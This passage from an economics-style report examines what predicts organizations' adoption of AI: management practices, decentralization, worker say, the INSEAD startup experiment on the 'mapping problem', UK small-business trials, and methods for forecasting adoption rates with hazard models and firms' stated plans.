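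Because the researchers measured management three years before AI use, AI can't have produced the higher scores. A lasting trait could still explain both the scores and the AI use. For example, an ambitious owner might have introduced performance targets in 2015 and AI in 2023. In an earlier article based on the survey, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) raises a similar possibility, that firms that prefer lean operations may be more likely to turn to AI. The comparison with robots makes it less likely that well-managed firms just buy more of everything, but an owner who likes software would produce the same pattern.

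AI was also the newest of the five technologies. Management may matter most while a technology is unfamiliar and few suppliers can say what works. If so, the link between management and AI would weaken as AI becomes routine. Coyle and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect this.

### Which practices matter?

Performance monitoring was most clearly linked to AI use. Among firms that found AI applicable, a score 0.1 higher for tracking performance measures was associated with a 2.2-percentage-point higher chance of using AI, and the same difference in the targets score was associated with a 1.7-point higher chance. The estimates for continuous improvement and employment practices were about 1 point each and not statistically significant. A call center that already records how long each call takes and how often customers ring back can tell within weeks whether an AI assistant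 is helping, while one without those records has to rely on staff opinions. Monitoring may also predict AI use because some firms want AI to watch their workers more closely.

This ranking of practices is fairly uncertain. When the researchers used management scores from 2023 and a larger sample, continuous improvement had the strongest link to AI adoption. When they adjusted for how many kinds of data analysis a firm did, the estimate for performance tracking fell to 1.4 points and was no longer significant, though the estimate for targets remained significant. Firms that track their performance may adopt AI partly because they have more data. But the adjustment may remove too much, because the kinds of data analysis it counts include algorithmic models, which some firms would call AI.

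Coyle and colleagues also compared who makes decisions in 574 firms with several sites. Firms where only headquarters could decide to introduce new products or services were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than firms with similar management scores that left this to their sites. Local managers may see uses for AI that headquarters would miss. A hotel manager, for example, may notice that guests keep asking the front desk the same 20 questions. The estimated effect of central control of hiring was almost as large, at 5.2 points, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Central control of product decisions was also associated with less use of robots, so the result is better evidence for decentralization in general than for anything specific to AI. Coyle and colleagues warn that it may also reflect other differences between firms, such as franchising.

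### What employers encourage

Differences in management may also help explain why AI use varies between countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a strong correlation (0.81) between countries' average management scores and the share of their firms that used AI in 2025. However, the comparison covers only eight countries, and the management scores come from interviews with manufacturers in 2013 and 2014. They also note that in Britain in 2023, 2% of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. These rates aren't adjusted for firm size or industry, which explain part of the gap.

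Their own survey, conducted in January and February 2026, covered about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries. Workers reported whether they used generative AI for their job, and whether their employer linked rewards to performance, promoted people on performance rather than length of service, and acted when someone consistently performed poorly. A worker whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on the questions about management was 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The link remained after adjustment for country, demographics and the employer's characteristics.

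These questions all concern employment practices, the part of management for which Coyle and colleagues found the weakest evidence. The two results may be compatible, because Coyle and colleagues studied whether a firm used AI in its processes in 2023, while Bick and colleagues studied whether an individual used it in 2026. An employee whose bonus depends on results has a reason to try a chatbot whatever the firm has decided about AI.

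Employers with higher scores were also more likely to encourage AI use, provide tools and offer training. Encouragement and tools strongly predicted whether a worker used AI, but training did not. Encouragement may also explain part of the gap between the United States, where 43% of workers used AI, and the six European countries, where the average was 32%. Differences in workers' age, sex, education and occupation, and in their employers' industry and size, explained 55% of this gap. When Bick and colleagues added encouragement, these factors together explained nearly all of it.

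This doesn't mean that European employers could close the rest of the gap just by encouraging workers to use AI. A company that has just bought AI licenses will naturally encourage its staff to use them, and workers who use AI are more likely to notice the encouragement. Because encouragement is so closely tied to the decision to adopt, it is of little use for predicting which organizations will adopt next. It is more useful for predicting how many workers will use AI in an organization that has already adopted it.

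### A say in decisions

Some apparent effects of management may come from the workers themselves, because well-run organizations attract educated people who would use AI anywhere. *From Exposure to Adoption* addresses this by comparing about 28,000 employees within the same occupations in 2024, adjusting for education, age, sex and industry. It examines which features of a job or workplace make people more likely to use AI when their occupation is well suited to it.

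The only workplace feature with a clear effect of its own was how much say employees had in decisions, for example whether managers consulted them before setting objectives or involved them in improving how work was done. Having one standard deviation more say raised AI use by 1.6 percentage points more in an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI than in an average occupation. That difference is noticeable given that only 12% of all workers used AI, though managers may also be more likely to consult people who are good with new tools.

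Workplace size, recent training and workers' control over the order and pace of their tasks had no clear effect once the analysis included the other factors. The estimate for training was as large as the one for a college education but less precise, so training may still matter. Across countries, AI use was more closely related to exposure where more workers received training, and this time employees' say in decisions made no clear difference. Both results are uncertain because the comparison covers only 35 countries.

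### Managers as gatekeepers

A manager can also slow adoption on purpose. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested what might lead one to do so. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. The videos summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it could displace workers, or, as a control, neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said what they intended to do about AI and staffing in their own teams.

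| Outcome | Effect of the job displacement video | Effect of the productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to adopt or expand AI | 0.40 standard deviations lower | None on average |
| Willingness to argue for more AI | 0.44 standard deviations lower | None on average |
| Planned staff numbers | About 0.2 standard deviations lower | None on average |
| Willingness to argue for hiring | None | None |

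An effect of 0.4 standard deviations means that about two in three managers who saw the displacement video were less keen on AI than the average manager in the control group, compared with one in two if the video had no effect. The video made managers want less AI and fewer staff. If they saw AI mainly as a way to replace staff, it should have made them want more AI and fewer staff. Most of the effect on AI plans came from managers seeing fewer benefits and more risks in AI, but these beliefs explained little of the fall in planned staffing.

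The productivity video may have failed because managers already believed most of its message. About three quarters of them said their teams used AI at least a few times a week. Among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video raised willingness to argue for it by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Merritt and colleagues conclude that middle managers can be decisive bottlenecks for AI, but their experiment shows only that managers' intentions are easy to shift. The managers reported their intentions minutes after watching a video, and nobody checked what they later did at work. Some held senior posts, and others may have had no power to block a tool their company had already bought.

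Better evidence of real obstruction comes from an older technology. Merritt and colleagues cite research by David Atkin and others on Pakistani soccer-ball factories, which were slow to adopt a cheaper way of cutting material because workers misled the owners about it. The factories paid cutters by the piece, so cutters lost money while they learned the new method. When the researchers offered workers a bonus of about a month's pay for showing that they could use it, more factories adopted it. Owners who want their staff to reveal what AI can do may have to reward them in the same way.

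### When workers don't wait for management

Workers can often start using a chatbot without waiting for management. Census figures show that this happens even in some American firms that report no AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites similar evidence of informal, worker-led use in Germany. Workers can most easily adopt a tool on their own when it is free or cheap, runs in a browser, needs no access to company systems and produces something they can check alone. A recruiter who wants help with a job advertisement needs nobody's permission unless the employer has forbidden it, but a bank clerk who handles confidential records on a computer that blocks outside websites has to wait for management.

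Poor management may even encourage this kind of use, if employees turn to their own tools because the company provides none.

However, workers who adopt AI unofficially can rarely redesign a process, because they control only their own part of it. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, and the claims handler spends an hour writing letters. A chatbot that halves the writing time saves 30 minutes, but the customer still waits almost ten days, because the claim spends most of that time in other people's queues. Shortening the wait requires changing who approves small claims, letting AI read the company's records and deciding who answers for its mistakes, none of which a claims handler can do alone.

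Workers may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Someone who tells the boss that a report now takes one hour instead of four may get three more reports to write, or may worry about losing the job. But when workers keep quiet, their colleagues never learn the method, and managers see no reason to reorganize the work.

MIT Sloan (2026) describes research at a healthcare organization that uses 141 AI tools. The researchers concluded that giving employees access to AI was not enough. Projects succeeded when the organization had a structure for experimenting together that kept its medical and other experts involved. Without one, people seldom resisted AI openly, but they gradually stopped taking part in the repeated testing and correction that a shared tool needs. Because the research covers only one organization, it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

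Surveys of workers show few signs so far that everyday AI use has changed the tasks in people's jobs. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, AI users were 10 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had given them new tasks, and 13 points more likely to say it had removed some. But a further analysis, designed to separate AI's effect from other changes in the same jobs, found no clear effect on either. The data come from 2024, when most users were new to AI.

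The same study cites Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that compares workplaces with and without support from management. About 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, compared with 17% where employers actively promoted its use. Employers may have promoted AI where it was most useful anyway, so the difference could overstate the effect of management support.

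## Can missing know-how be supplied from outside?

Organizations with expertise or good managers may use AI more because of those traits, or because of something else that goes with them. Researchers can test this by giving know-how to a random half of a group of organizations. If that half then uses AI more than the other half, a lack of know-how was holding the organizations back. In one large experiment, startups did much more with AI after learning how other companies had reorganized around it. The evidence that outside help gets organizations to start using AI is much weaker.

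### 515 startups with the same tools

In September 2025 the business school INSEAD began an online accelerator, a short program that trains startups and introduces them to investors. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) used it for an experiment on 515 startups from around the world, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that 255 were in the treated group and 260 in the control group. Half the startups had four people or fewer. At the start, 53% had launched a product, 55% had customers and about a third had revenue.

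Every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, plus a three-hour technical class each week. The groups differed mainly in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group learned standard startup methods, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea cheaply. The treated group studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI.

One of these companies, FazeShift, collects payment on unpaid invoices. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen describes the usual process as eight steps, with clerks copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. An AI tool that drafts reminder emails would speed up one step. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and left people to handle the exceptions it flagged.

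| Outcome | Control group | Treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use cases found | 6.1 | 8.8 | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | Not given | Not given | 12% more |
| Startups that acquired paying customers | About 61% | About 72% | 11 points, or 18% |
| Revenue | Not given | Not given | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | About $560,000 | About $340,000 | $220,000, or 39.5%, less |
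| Demand for labor | Not given | Not given | No change |

The customer rates and the amounts of capital in the two group columns are calculated from the reported differences.

The treated startups found their extra uses for AI mainly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages. The extra tasks were also internal, such as building products and financial models, while the number of meetings with customers and investors hardly changed.

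### The mapping problem

Kim and colleagues call the obstacle the mapping problem, meaning that a firm has to discover where AI is valuable in its work and how to use it there. People tend to look for uses close to what they already do. A support manager thinks of a support chatbot, and a programmer thinks of code. The most valuable use may span several people's jobs, so nobody sees it from their own job alone. Speeding up a single step also achieves little if the rest of the process stays the same.

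Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so the design separates this problem from access. If the startups had lacked only those, the two groups should have done equally well. But no group went without them, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. The case studies might have been useless to a founder who had no AI credits and had never built anything with AI.

The workshops taught founders about AI and also encouraged them to use it throughout the business, according to the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025). Founders who hear every week that successful companies rely on AI may try harder to find uses, or report more of them. Reviewers checked each reported use and removed duplicates, which limits exaggeration but can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of enthusiasm.

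Nearly everyone in the experiment was already using AI, which is the most important limit for a forecaster. The median startup had about three uses before the program began. The experiment therefore measured depth of use, and it can't show whether the same workshops would raise the rate at which non-users adopt AI.

The blogger thinkingaides reports in *The Mapping Problem*, a set of notes on the full paper, that the gains did not depend on whether the founders had a technical background. That suggests the founders lacked knowledge of where to use AI more than they lacked programming skill. However, all of them were taking technical classes, and with only 515 startups the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference between technical and non-technical founders.

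### How certain are the gains?

The rise in use cases is the firmest result because it is large and the researchers had named the number of use cases as a primary outcome before they had any results. The customer result is less precise. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives the 11-point difference a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 percentage points. Treated startups were also 4.7 points more likely to launch a product, but by the same calculation, chance could explain that.

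The revenue result is the least certain of the main findings. The researchers had registered revenue as a secondary outcome, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. By thinkingaides's reading of a chart in the paper, 48.1% of the control group had revenue, compared with 46.6% of the treated group. So the gain seems to have come from higher revenue among the startups that had any, rather than from more startups earning revenue.

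Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn a combined $200,000 and the other ten earn $80,000 each, for a total of $1 million. If those ten earned $170,000 each instead, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high with no change at the other 90. A near doubling of average revenue therefore gives little reason to expect revenue to double at a typical startup. The average is also imprecise when it depends on so few firms. In the experiment, the top tenth of each group was about 26 startups, and random assignment can easily put a few more future successes in one group than in the other.

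Kim and colleagues also estimate that each additional use case raised revenue by 26%. This isn't separate evidence, because 2.7 extra uses at 26% each compound to about 1.9 times the revenue. The estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of uses, but they may also have changed what founders decided to sell.

The capital figure is the amount founders said they would need, not the amount they raised. One case study covered Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its work as a service from the start, which let it delay raising money. Some of the treated founders may have given a lower figure because they had just learned that delaying was a good strategy.

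Kim and colleagues followed the startups for about ten weeks. They had planned to check which ones were still operating six months after the program, but their paper came out before then. They also counted tasks without measuring how well the startups did them. Thinkingaides points to a startup that replaced a part-time designer with AI, a change that could produce more designs but worse ones.

The registration lists 585 startups, 70 more than the results cover. Buteau reports only 1.6% attrition during the study, so most of the missing startups probably dropped out before the workshops began. If so, they left without knowing which workshop they would get, and their absence shouldn't have biased the comparison.

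### Would it work in older or larger organizations?

Accelerator startups are unusual even among startups. *Beyond Demo Day* (2026), which covers about 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators, found that ventures that already looked stronger were more likely to enter an accelerator. Founders who apply to a program about AI presumably also want to use it. A team of four can change how it works quickly, while a hospital that wants AI to schedule surgeries has to persuade surgeons, nurses, the IT department and probably its lawyers.

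In American factories, by contrast, productivity fell after they adopted industrial AI, at least at first, and it fell most in older factories. An older factory could learn from case studies where to use AI, but it would still have to dismantle its old process.

Interviews at 20 video game studios by Wharton Generative AI Labs (2026) suggest that established companies rarely reorganize completely around AI. Only three studios had done so, and all three had been built around AI from the start. They used small teams of generalists, and AI did much of the production. Some of the other studios had stalled because staff resisted or because nobody could get the staff's unwritten knowledge into a form that AI could use.

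Older organizations could still gain more than startups from the right examples, because they have more processes where AI might be useful. The startup result is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, which could be larger or smaller. A large company could measure the effect by giving the case studies to a random half of its departments and comparing how many processes each half had redesigned a year later.

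### Trials with small British businesses

Before ChatGPT existed, London tried a similar idea with the "Grow with AI" trial, which offered shops, restaurants and hotels help with established AI products. Riom, Valero and Oliveira-Cunha describe three groups in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*. One could attend events with AI suppliers, another got a caseworker and a voucher, and a control group received only written information.

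Problems with recruiting businesses and running the program left the trial with too small a sample to show whether either kind of help raised adoption. Suppose each group had 50 businesses, and ten adopted AI with a caseworker compared with five without. The caseworkers may have doubled the adoption rate, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a fifth of the time.

Anyone who plans to spread AI by offering advice could face the same recruitment problem. Owners who see no use for AI have little reason to sign up for help in finding one, which is close to the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described. But take-up may also have been low because owners were too busy or didn't trust the offer.

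The city then turned to simpler technology. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, lessons from the trial shaped an online marketplace that opened in March 2021 and focused on ready-to-use products such as accounting software and online shops. The Mayor of London's *Mayor unveils £12m AI support package to help London's small businesses* (2026) announced a new AI program in June and said that fewer than one in six of the capital's small and medium-sized businesses used AI tools.

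A newer trial should be more informative about consultants. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a plan to invite 300 to 400 small and medium-sized UK businesses to half-day AI workshops in December 2025, then randomly assign them to one of three groups:

| Group | Workshop | Free professional AI tool for a year | Free consulting for nine months | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | No | No | About 200 |
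| Tool | Yes | Yes | No | About 50 |
| Tool and consulting | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 50 |

Comparing the tool group with the control group isolates the effect of free access, and comparing the two groups that have the tool isolates the effect of consulting. The second comparison comes closest to testing whether outsiders can supply missing know-how. To measure depth as well as adoption, the researchers will record the number of AI tools each business uses, the share of its employees who use them and the business functions involved.

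The trial has no results in the registry yet. Support for the businesses runs until the end of December 2026, and the study ends at the end of 2027. The trial may miss a useful effect because the two smaller groups have only about 50 businesses each. If half the tool group used AI in at least three functions, consulting would have to raise that share to about 77% for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Because every business attends a workshop, the trial also can't measure the workshop's own effect.

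The British government also paid part of the cost of AI courses for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services, through its Flexible AI Upskilling Fund. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) reports how the scheme ran and where the firms started, so it can't yet show whether the training led more of them to use AI.

### Cities in place of programmers

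Some evidence comes from the early internet. A firm in a big city can hire contractors and consultants more easily than one in a small town. If outsiders can replace in-house expertise, a firm's own programmers should matter less in the city. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2008) tested this in *Understanding the Inputs into Innovation* with data on 86,879 American workplaces.

All the workplaces had more than 100 employees, and the data run to the end of 2000. The researchers looked at a demanding use of the internet, connecting it to business software so that staff could, for example, look up stock levels through a web browser. They didn't count email or ordinary browsing. They defined a big city as a metropolitan area with more than 500,000 people.

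In simplified form, they modeled the net benefit of investing as

net benefit = *αz* + *γE* + *φzE* + other factors,

where *z* is 1 in a big city and 0 elsewhere, and *E* is the number of programmers at the workplace. Another programmer adds *γ* outside a big city and *γ* + *φ* inside one. If *φ* is negative, the city partly substitutes for programmers. If it is positive, each makes the other more useful.

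Forman and colleagues found that being in a big city partly substitutes for having programmers on staff. To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose that outside big cities 10% of workplaces without programmers invest, compared with 20% of those with ten programmers, and that the rates inside big cities are 14% and 21%. Programmers then add 10 points outside big cities but only 7 inside. Being in a big city adds 4 points for workplaces without programmers and 1 point for those with ten.

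Programmers elsewhere in the same company also helped. In their 2006 draft, Forman and colleagues report that workplaces acted as if they could draw on staff at other sites instead of local suppliers. A small branch of a large company may therefore have access to far more expertise than its own staff have. This could be one reason hospitals that belong to a system use AI more than independent ones.

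Outside expertise can substitute for in-house knowledge because a firm can use a contractor's work without learning what the contractor knows. A company that pays someone to connect its stock records to the web gets a working system even if its staff never understand the code, but it needs more knowledge of its own if it wants to change the system after the contractor has left. Substitution is therefore compatible with the theory of absorptive capacity, in which firms that know more gain more from outside knowledge.

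The study inferred the use of outside help from a firm's location, which makes it weaker evidence on this question. Big cities also have more competition and better-educated workers, and their programmers may be more skilled. The internet's rapid spread took most businesses by surprise, so the researchers treated location and staffing as settled before firms decided to invest. The surprise makes it less likely that firms hired programmers or moved to cities because of the technology, but it doesn't rule out other differences between city and country firms.

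If AI follows the same pattern, a forecaster who gives in-house expertise the same weight everywhere will underestimate its importance for isolated organizations and overestimate it for those with plenty of help nearby. Distance may matter less now that consultants can work by video call and suppliers deliver AI over the internet. Still, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais report lower adoption in British regions far from London and the South East. They studied small and medium-sized firms, which have the most to gain from outside help, but regional differences in industry mix could also explain the gap.

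### Buying AI or building it

A firm that buys finished AI software needs less expertise to start using it, much as early users of service bureaus could do without programmers. Hospitals seem to get this benefit from the suppliers of their records systems. But buyers still need staff who can choose the software and connect it to the firm's data. In the French data from 2018, engineers were associated with AI adoption even in firms that bought their AI.

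Firms that build their own AI may get more out of it than firms that buy it. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites a French study by Calvino and Fontanelli in which AI users were more productive largely because productive firms were more likely to adopt AI. Among firms that developed AI in-house, however, the advantage did not come mainly from this selection. Developing AI may teach a firm things about its own work that buying it doesn't. The firms able to build AI may also have unusually good staff, and might do well with a purchased system too.

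Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, suggest why building AI in-house could matter. They trace productivity gains from AI to lasting knowledge about how to run a particular firm, which employees gain by doing the work. The gains come from jobs that both require AI skills and build this knowledge. An insurer that hires a consultancy to automate its claims would get the system, but the consultants would leave with much of what they had learned about why it fails on certain claims.

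Custom systems are harder to get working, however. Nielsen discusses a widely cited 2025 report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, in which only 5% of custom AI tools for businesses succeeded. Half of the companies surveyed had tried general-purpose AI and 40% had succeeded with it, or four in five of those that tried. Nielsen considers the report very weak, partly because it looked for a measurable effect on profit within about six months. The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often AI fails, but a large gap in success between custom and general tools is plausible. This gap differs from the one between built and bought AI, since a company can buy a custom system from a supplier.

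Most organizations are still far from facing that choice. Bharier and colleagues describe most AI use in small and medium-sized UK firms as shallow. They expect more changes to jobs and skills as custom-built systems spread.

Buying and building can also be combined. McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies* draws on interviews with companies organized around AI, many of which bought all the tools for their internal operations. One young company connected ready-made products so that AI transcribed every sales call and sent the team a weekly summary. This required no custom software, but somebody had to notice that the calls contained information the whole team could use. The technology lead at a digital health company said it does not buy the products that define it.

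### What outsiders can and can't replace

Consultants are well placed to help with the mapping problem because they see many clients. A consultant who has redesigned billing at ten dental practices can show the eleventh where AI helps, just as political consultants can apply what they learn in one campaign to the next. They are less useful when every client's work is different, or when the difficulty is unwritten rules that only the staff know.

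Software vendors can spread what they spend on learning over thousands of customers. They do best with tasks that most customers do in the same way, such as writing up a medical appointment. But a vendor has little reason to tell a customer that a rival's product would be better, or that the process needs no software at all. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, warns that a company that commits to one AI provider too early may be stuck with the wrong platform six months or a year later. To avoid this, a company needs someone inside it who can judge the alternatives.

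Engineers whom an AI company sends to work inside a customer's business could supply more of the missing know-how. They know the technology, have seen it used in other companies and can learn the customer's routines by sitting with its staff. But success stories from such projects would be weak evidence, because AI companies will tend to send engineers to large customers that are already committed to using AI. A fair test would compare similar customers with and without the engineers, and would continue after the engineers left. The customer would have acquired the expertise if its own staff went on to redesign another process without help, but not if its use of AI declined.

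## How much do these traits improve a forecast?

Know-how, money and management help a forecaster only when the forecaster can turn them into a number, such as the share of firms that will use AI in ten years. These traits predict which groups of organizations will adopt AI first much better than they predict when those groups will adopt it.

### A forecast with two groups

Suppose a fifth of firms have high capacity, meaning technical staff, usable data and managers who want to try AI. Many of them are large, so together they employ 60% of workers. Their hazard rate, the yearly chance that a non-adopter adopts, is 0.20, and every other firm's is 0.05. If firms adopt steadily through the year, the share of a group that has adopted after *t* years is

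1 − *e*⁻ʰᵗ,

where *h* is the hazard rate and *e* is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.20, 18% of non-adopters adopt within a year rather than 20%, because the number left to adopt shrinks from month to month.

| Group | Share of firms | Share of employment | Hazard rate | Adopted after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 86% |
| All others | 80% | 40% | 0.05 | 39% |

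After ten years, 49% of firms have adopted AI. Weighted by employment, the figure is 68%, assuming that firm size doesn't affect adoption within each group.

A forecaster who didn't know about the two groups would see only the average hazard rate, which starts at 0.08 (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05). Extrapolating that rate predicts that 55% of firms will adopt within ten years, six percentage points more than actually do. The forecast is too high because high-capacity firms tend to adopt first, so they make up only 11% of the remaining non-adopters after five years and 5% after ten. The average hazard rate therefore falls to 0.066 and then to 0.058, even though each firm's own rate stays the same.

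Over one year, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a short-term forecast can ignore the groups. But the difference matters over longer periods, with half of all firms using AI after 8.7 years in the single-rate forecast and 10.4 years in the two-group forecast. The groups matter even more for forecasting the share of workers employed by firms that use AI. When 55% of firms use it, assuming that they also employ 55% of workers gives an estimate 13 percentage points too low.

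The example also assumes that both hazard rates stay constant for a decade, which is unlikely. If both were twice as high from the start, 70% of firms would adopt within ten years instead of 49%. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace by a factor of two would therefore be off by 21 percentage points, compared with six for one who ignored the trait.

### Why a real effect may predict little

A trait with a large, statistically significant effect can still be a poor predictor of which organizations will adopt, particularly when few do. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample of US public companies, those in the top quarter by revenue had about a 9.6% chance of adopting ChatGPT Enterprise in a given year, compared with 2.7% for the rest. A forecaster who predicted that the whole top quarter would adopt next year would be wrong about nine in ten of those companies and would miss almost half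 of all adopters. A forecaster who predicted that no company would adopt would be right about more than 95% of the sample.

A fairer score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome, counting adoption as 1 and non-adoption as 0. Knowing whether a company is in the top quarter cuts this error by only about 2%, compared with giving every company the same average chance. In the two-group example, knowing a firm's group cuts the error by 4% one year ahead and by 14% ten years ahead. Traits help most when the forecast looks far enough ahead that many organizations, but not nearly all, will have adopted.

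Effects of different traits also overlap, so forecasters can't add them up. In 2024, the unadjusted gaps in hospitals' use of predictive AI by system membership, size, nonprofit ownership and urban location added up to 147 points, but two percentages can't differ by more than 100. Many hospitals have several of these traits, so each gap includes part of the others. The adjusted gaps for 2025 add up to 46 points, though that survey also used a broader definition of AI.

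Correlated traits can also hide each other's effects. Allen notes that younger firms are more likely to be small but also tend to be active AI users. A forecast based on size alone would therefore be too low for a new firm with five employees and too high for an old firm of the same size.

Size itself separates fewer firms than the published gaps suggest. Willison averaged the Census Bureau's six most recent survey readings up to early October 2026:

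| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, rates of AI use differ by less than three percentage points between size groups, and the smallest firms are ahead of those with 5 to 19 employees. By Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Size is therefore nearly useless for telling one typical firm from another in a forecast of the share of firms using AI. It is much more useful for a forecast about employment, because the few firms with at least 250 employees provide more than half of all jobs.

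### Effects that change over time

A coefficient estimated from early adopters reflects the people, products and prices of that time. In the Census Bureau's older series, which asked about AI in producing goods or services, Allen found similar adoption rates among firms with fewer than 50 employees, 50 to 99, and 100 to 249. Under the newer, broader question, larger firms were more clearly ahead. A forecaster estimating the effect of size in 2024 would have found almost none below 250 employees. Part of the change comes from the new wording, but that is also a problem for forecasters, who have to predict what a survey will find.

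The European evidence on barriers to adoption changed even though the question stayed the same. Low adoption was associated with complaints about cost from 2021 to 2024, but with complaints about mismatch, such as a lack of expertise, in 2025. A forecaster relying on a model fitted to the first four years would have watched prices just as expertise began to matter more.

Some traits predict adoption but not depth of use. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. Among adopters, however, revenue per employee had no statistically significant link with any of the study's four measures of how heavily a company used the product. Larger companies were also more likely to adopt, but they used ChatGPT less per employee.

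The total output of ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of the growth came from organizations that were already customers in June. A forecast of AI demand that only predicted which organizations would adopt next would have missed that half, even if it identified every new adopter correctly.

### Do the models work on new data?

The best test of a forecasting model is how well it predicts firms or years that weren't used to build it. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test for organizations' adoption of AI. They report how well a model fits the data it was built on, which usually overstates how well it would forecast because some of the fit is luck. Even by this measure, the British management study explained only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI, and Chatterji and colleagues' models of earlier investment explained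 6 to 8%.

The test would not be hard to run, because the investment study covers adoption in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The researchers could estimate the effects from 2024 alone, rank the remaining companies by their predicted chance of adopting, and count how many of the 2025 adopters were near the top. They should then compare the result with a ranking by headcount. If adding research spending, overhead and software did not improve on the headcount ranking, a forecaster could use headcount alone.

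Broad groups offer a rough substitute. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the share of large British firms using AI rose from less than 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while small firms reached 26%. A 2023 forecast that large firms would stay ahead would have been right, but their lead was no reason to expect their adoption rate to more than double in two years.

### Firms' own plans

A simple alternative is to ask firms what they intend to do. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and forecasters can compare the answers with the adoption rate six months later.

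Businesses' first plans for using AI were too ambitious. In the autumn of 2023, 3.8% of businesses used AI and 6.5% expected to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). The following spring the rate was 5.4%, according to the New Hampshire news site Manchester Ink Link. Plans made at the start of 2025 were much more accurate. About 9% of businesses expected to use AI, and Allen found that about that share did at the end of June.

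Businesses' plans to use AI also predicted a change in the pace of adoption. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. The expected share began to climb faster in August 2024, while actual use kept growing at its earlier pace until the beginning of 2025, when it also sped up. Firm size and age could not have predicted this change, because neither had changed.

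Later in 2025, 13.7% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*. Nobody can check that forecast properly, because the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November, before the six months had passed.

Bonney and colleagues found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. Kent Applied's readings for the six surveys taken six months later, from mid-May to late July, average 21.1%, so firms had made about four fifths of the predicted increase. The rate passed 22% in early August, slightly later than expected, and was 24.6% by October 4.

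By then, more firms were using AI than had planned to in the later surveys. In Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses said they expected to use AI. In October, six months after the last of those surveys, more than 24% were using it.

| When firms were asked | Expected to use AI within six months | Used AI about six months later | Plans were |
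|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 1.1 points too high |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% | About 9% | Roughly right |
| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 22% | 21.1% | 0.9 points too high |
| April 2026 | At most 23% | 24.2% to 24.6% | At least 1 point too low |

The first two rows use the old question, and the last two use the broader one. However, the 24.2% comes from the first survey to call AI "Super Intelligence".

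Errors of about a point are small, but adoption doesn't change much in six months, so plans need to beat even simpler forecasts. Plans were clearly more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been off by more than three points in both recent comparisons. They were no more accurate than a straight-line forecast, at least in the latest comparison. Extending the average rise since November 2025 from April to October would also have predicted about 23%.

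The two questions also cover different lengths of time. A bakery that expects to use AI once in the next six months can truthfully say yes, but it will count as a user only if that use falls within the two weeks before a later survey. Some of the apparent shortfall in the first half of 2026 may come from such businesses rather than from abandoned plans.

Plans for a single industry are harder to judge. Finance and insurance firms expected their rate of AI use to rise by about 3 points after November 2025, and the Census Bureau found no significant change by the spring. But Goldschlag puts the standard error of industry figures at 1 to 3 points, so the survey could easily have missed a rise of that size.

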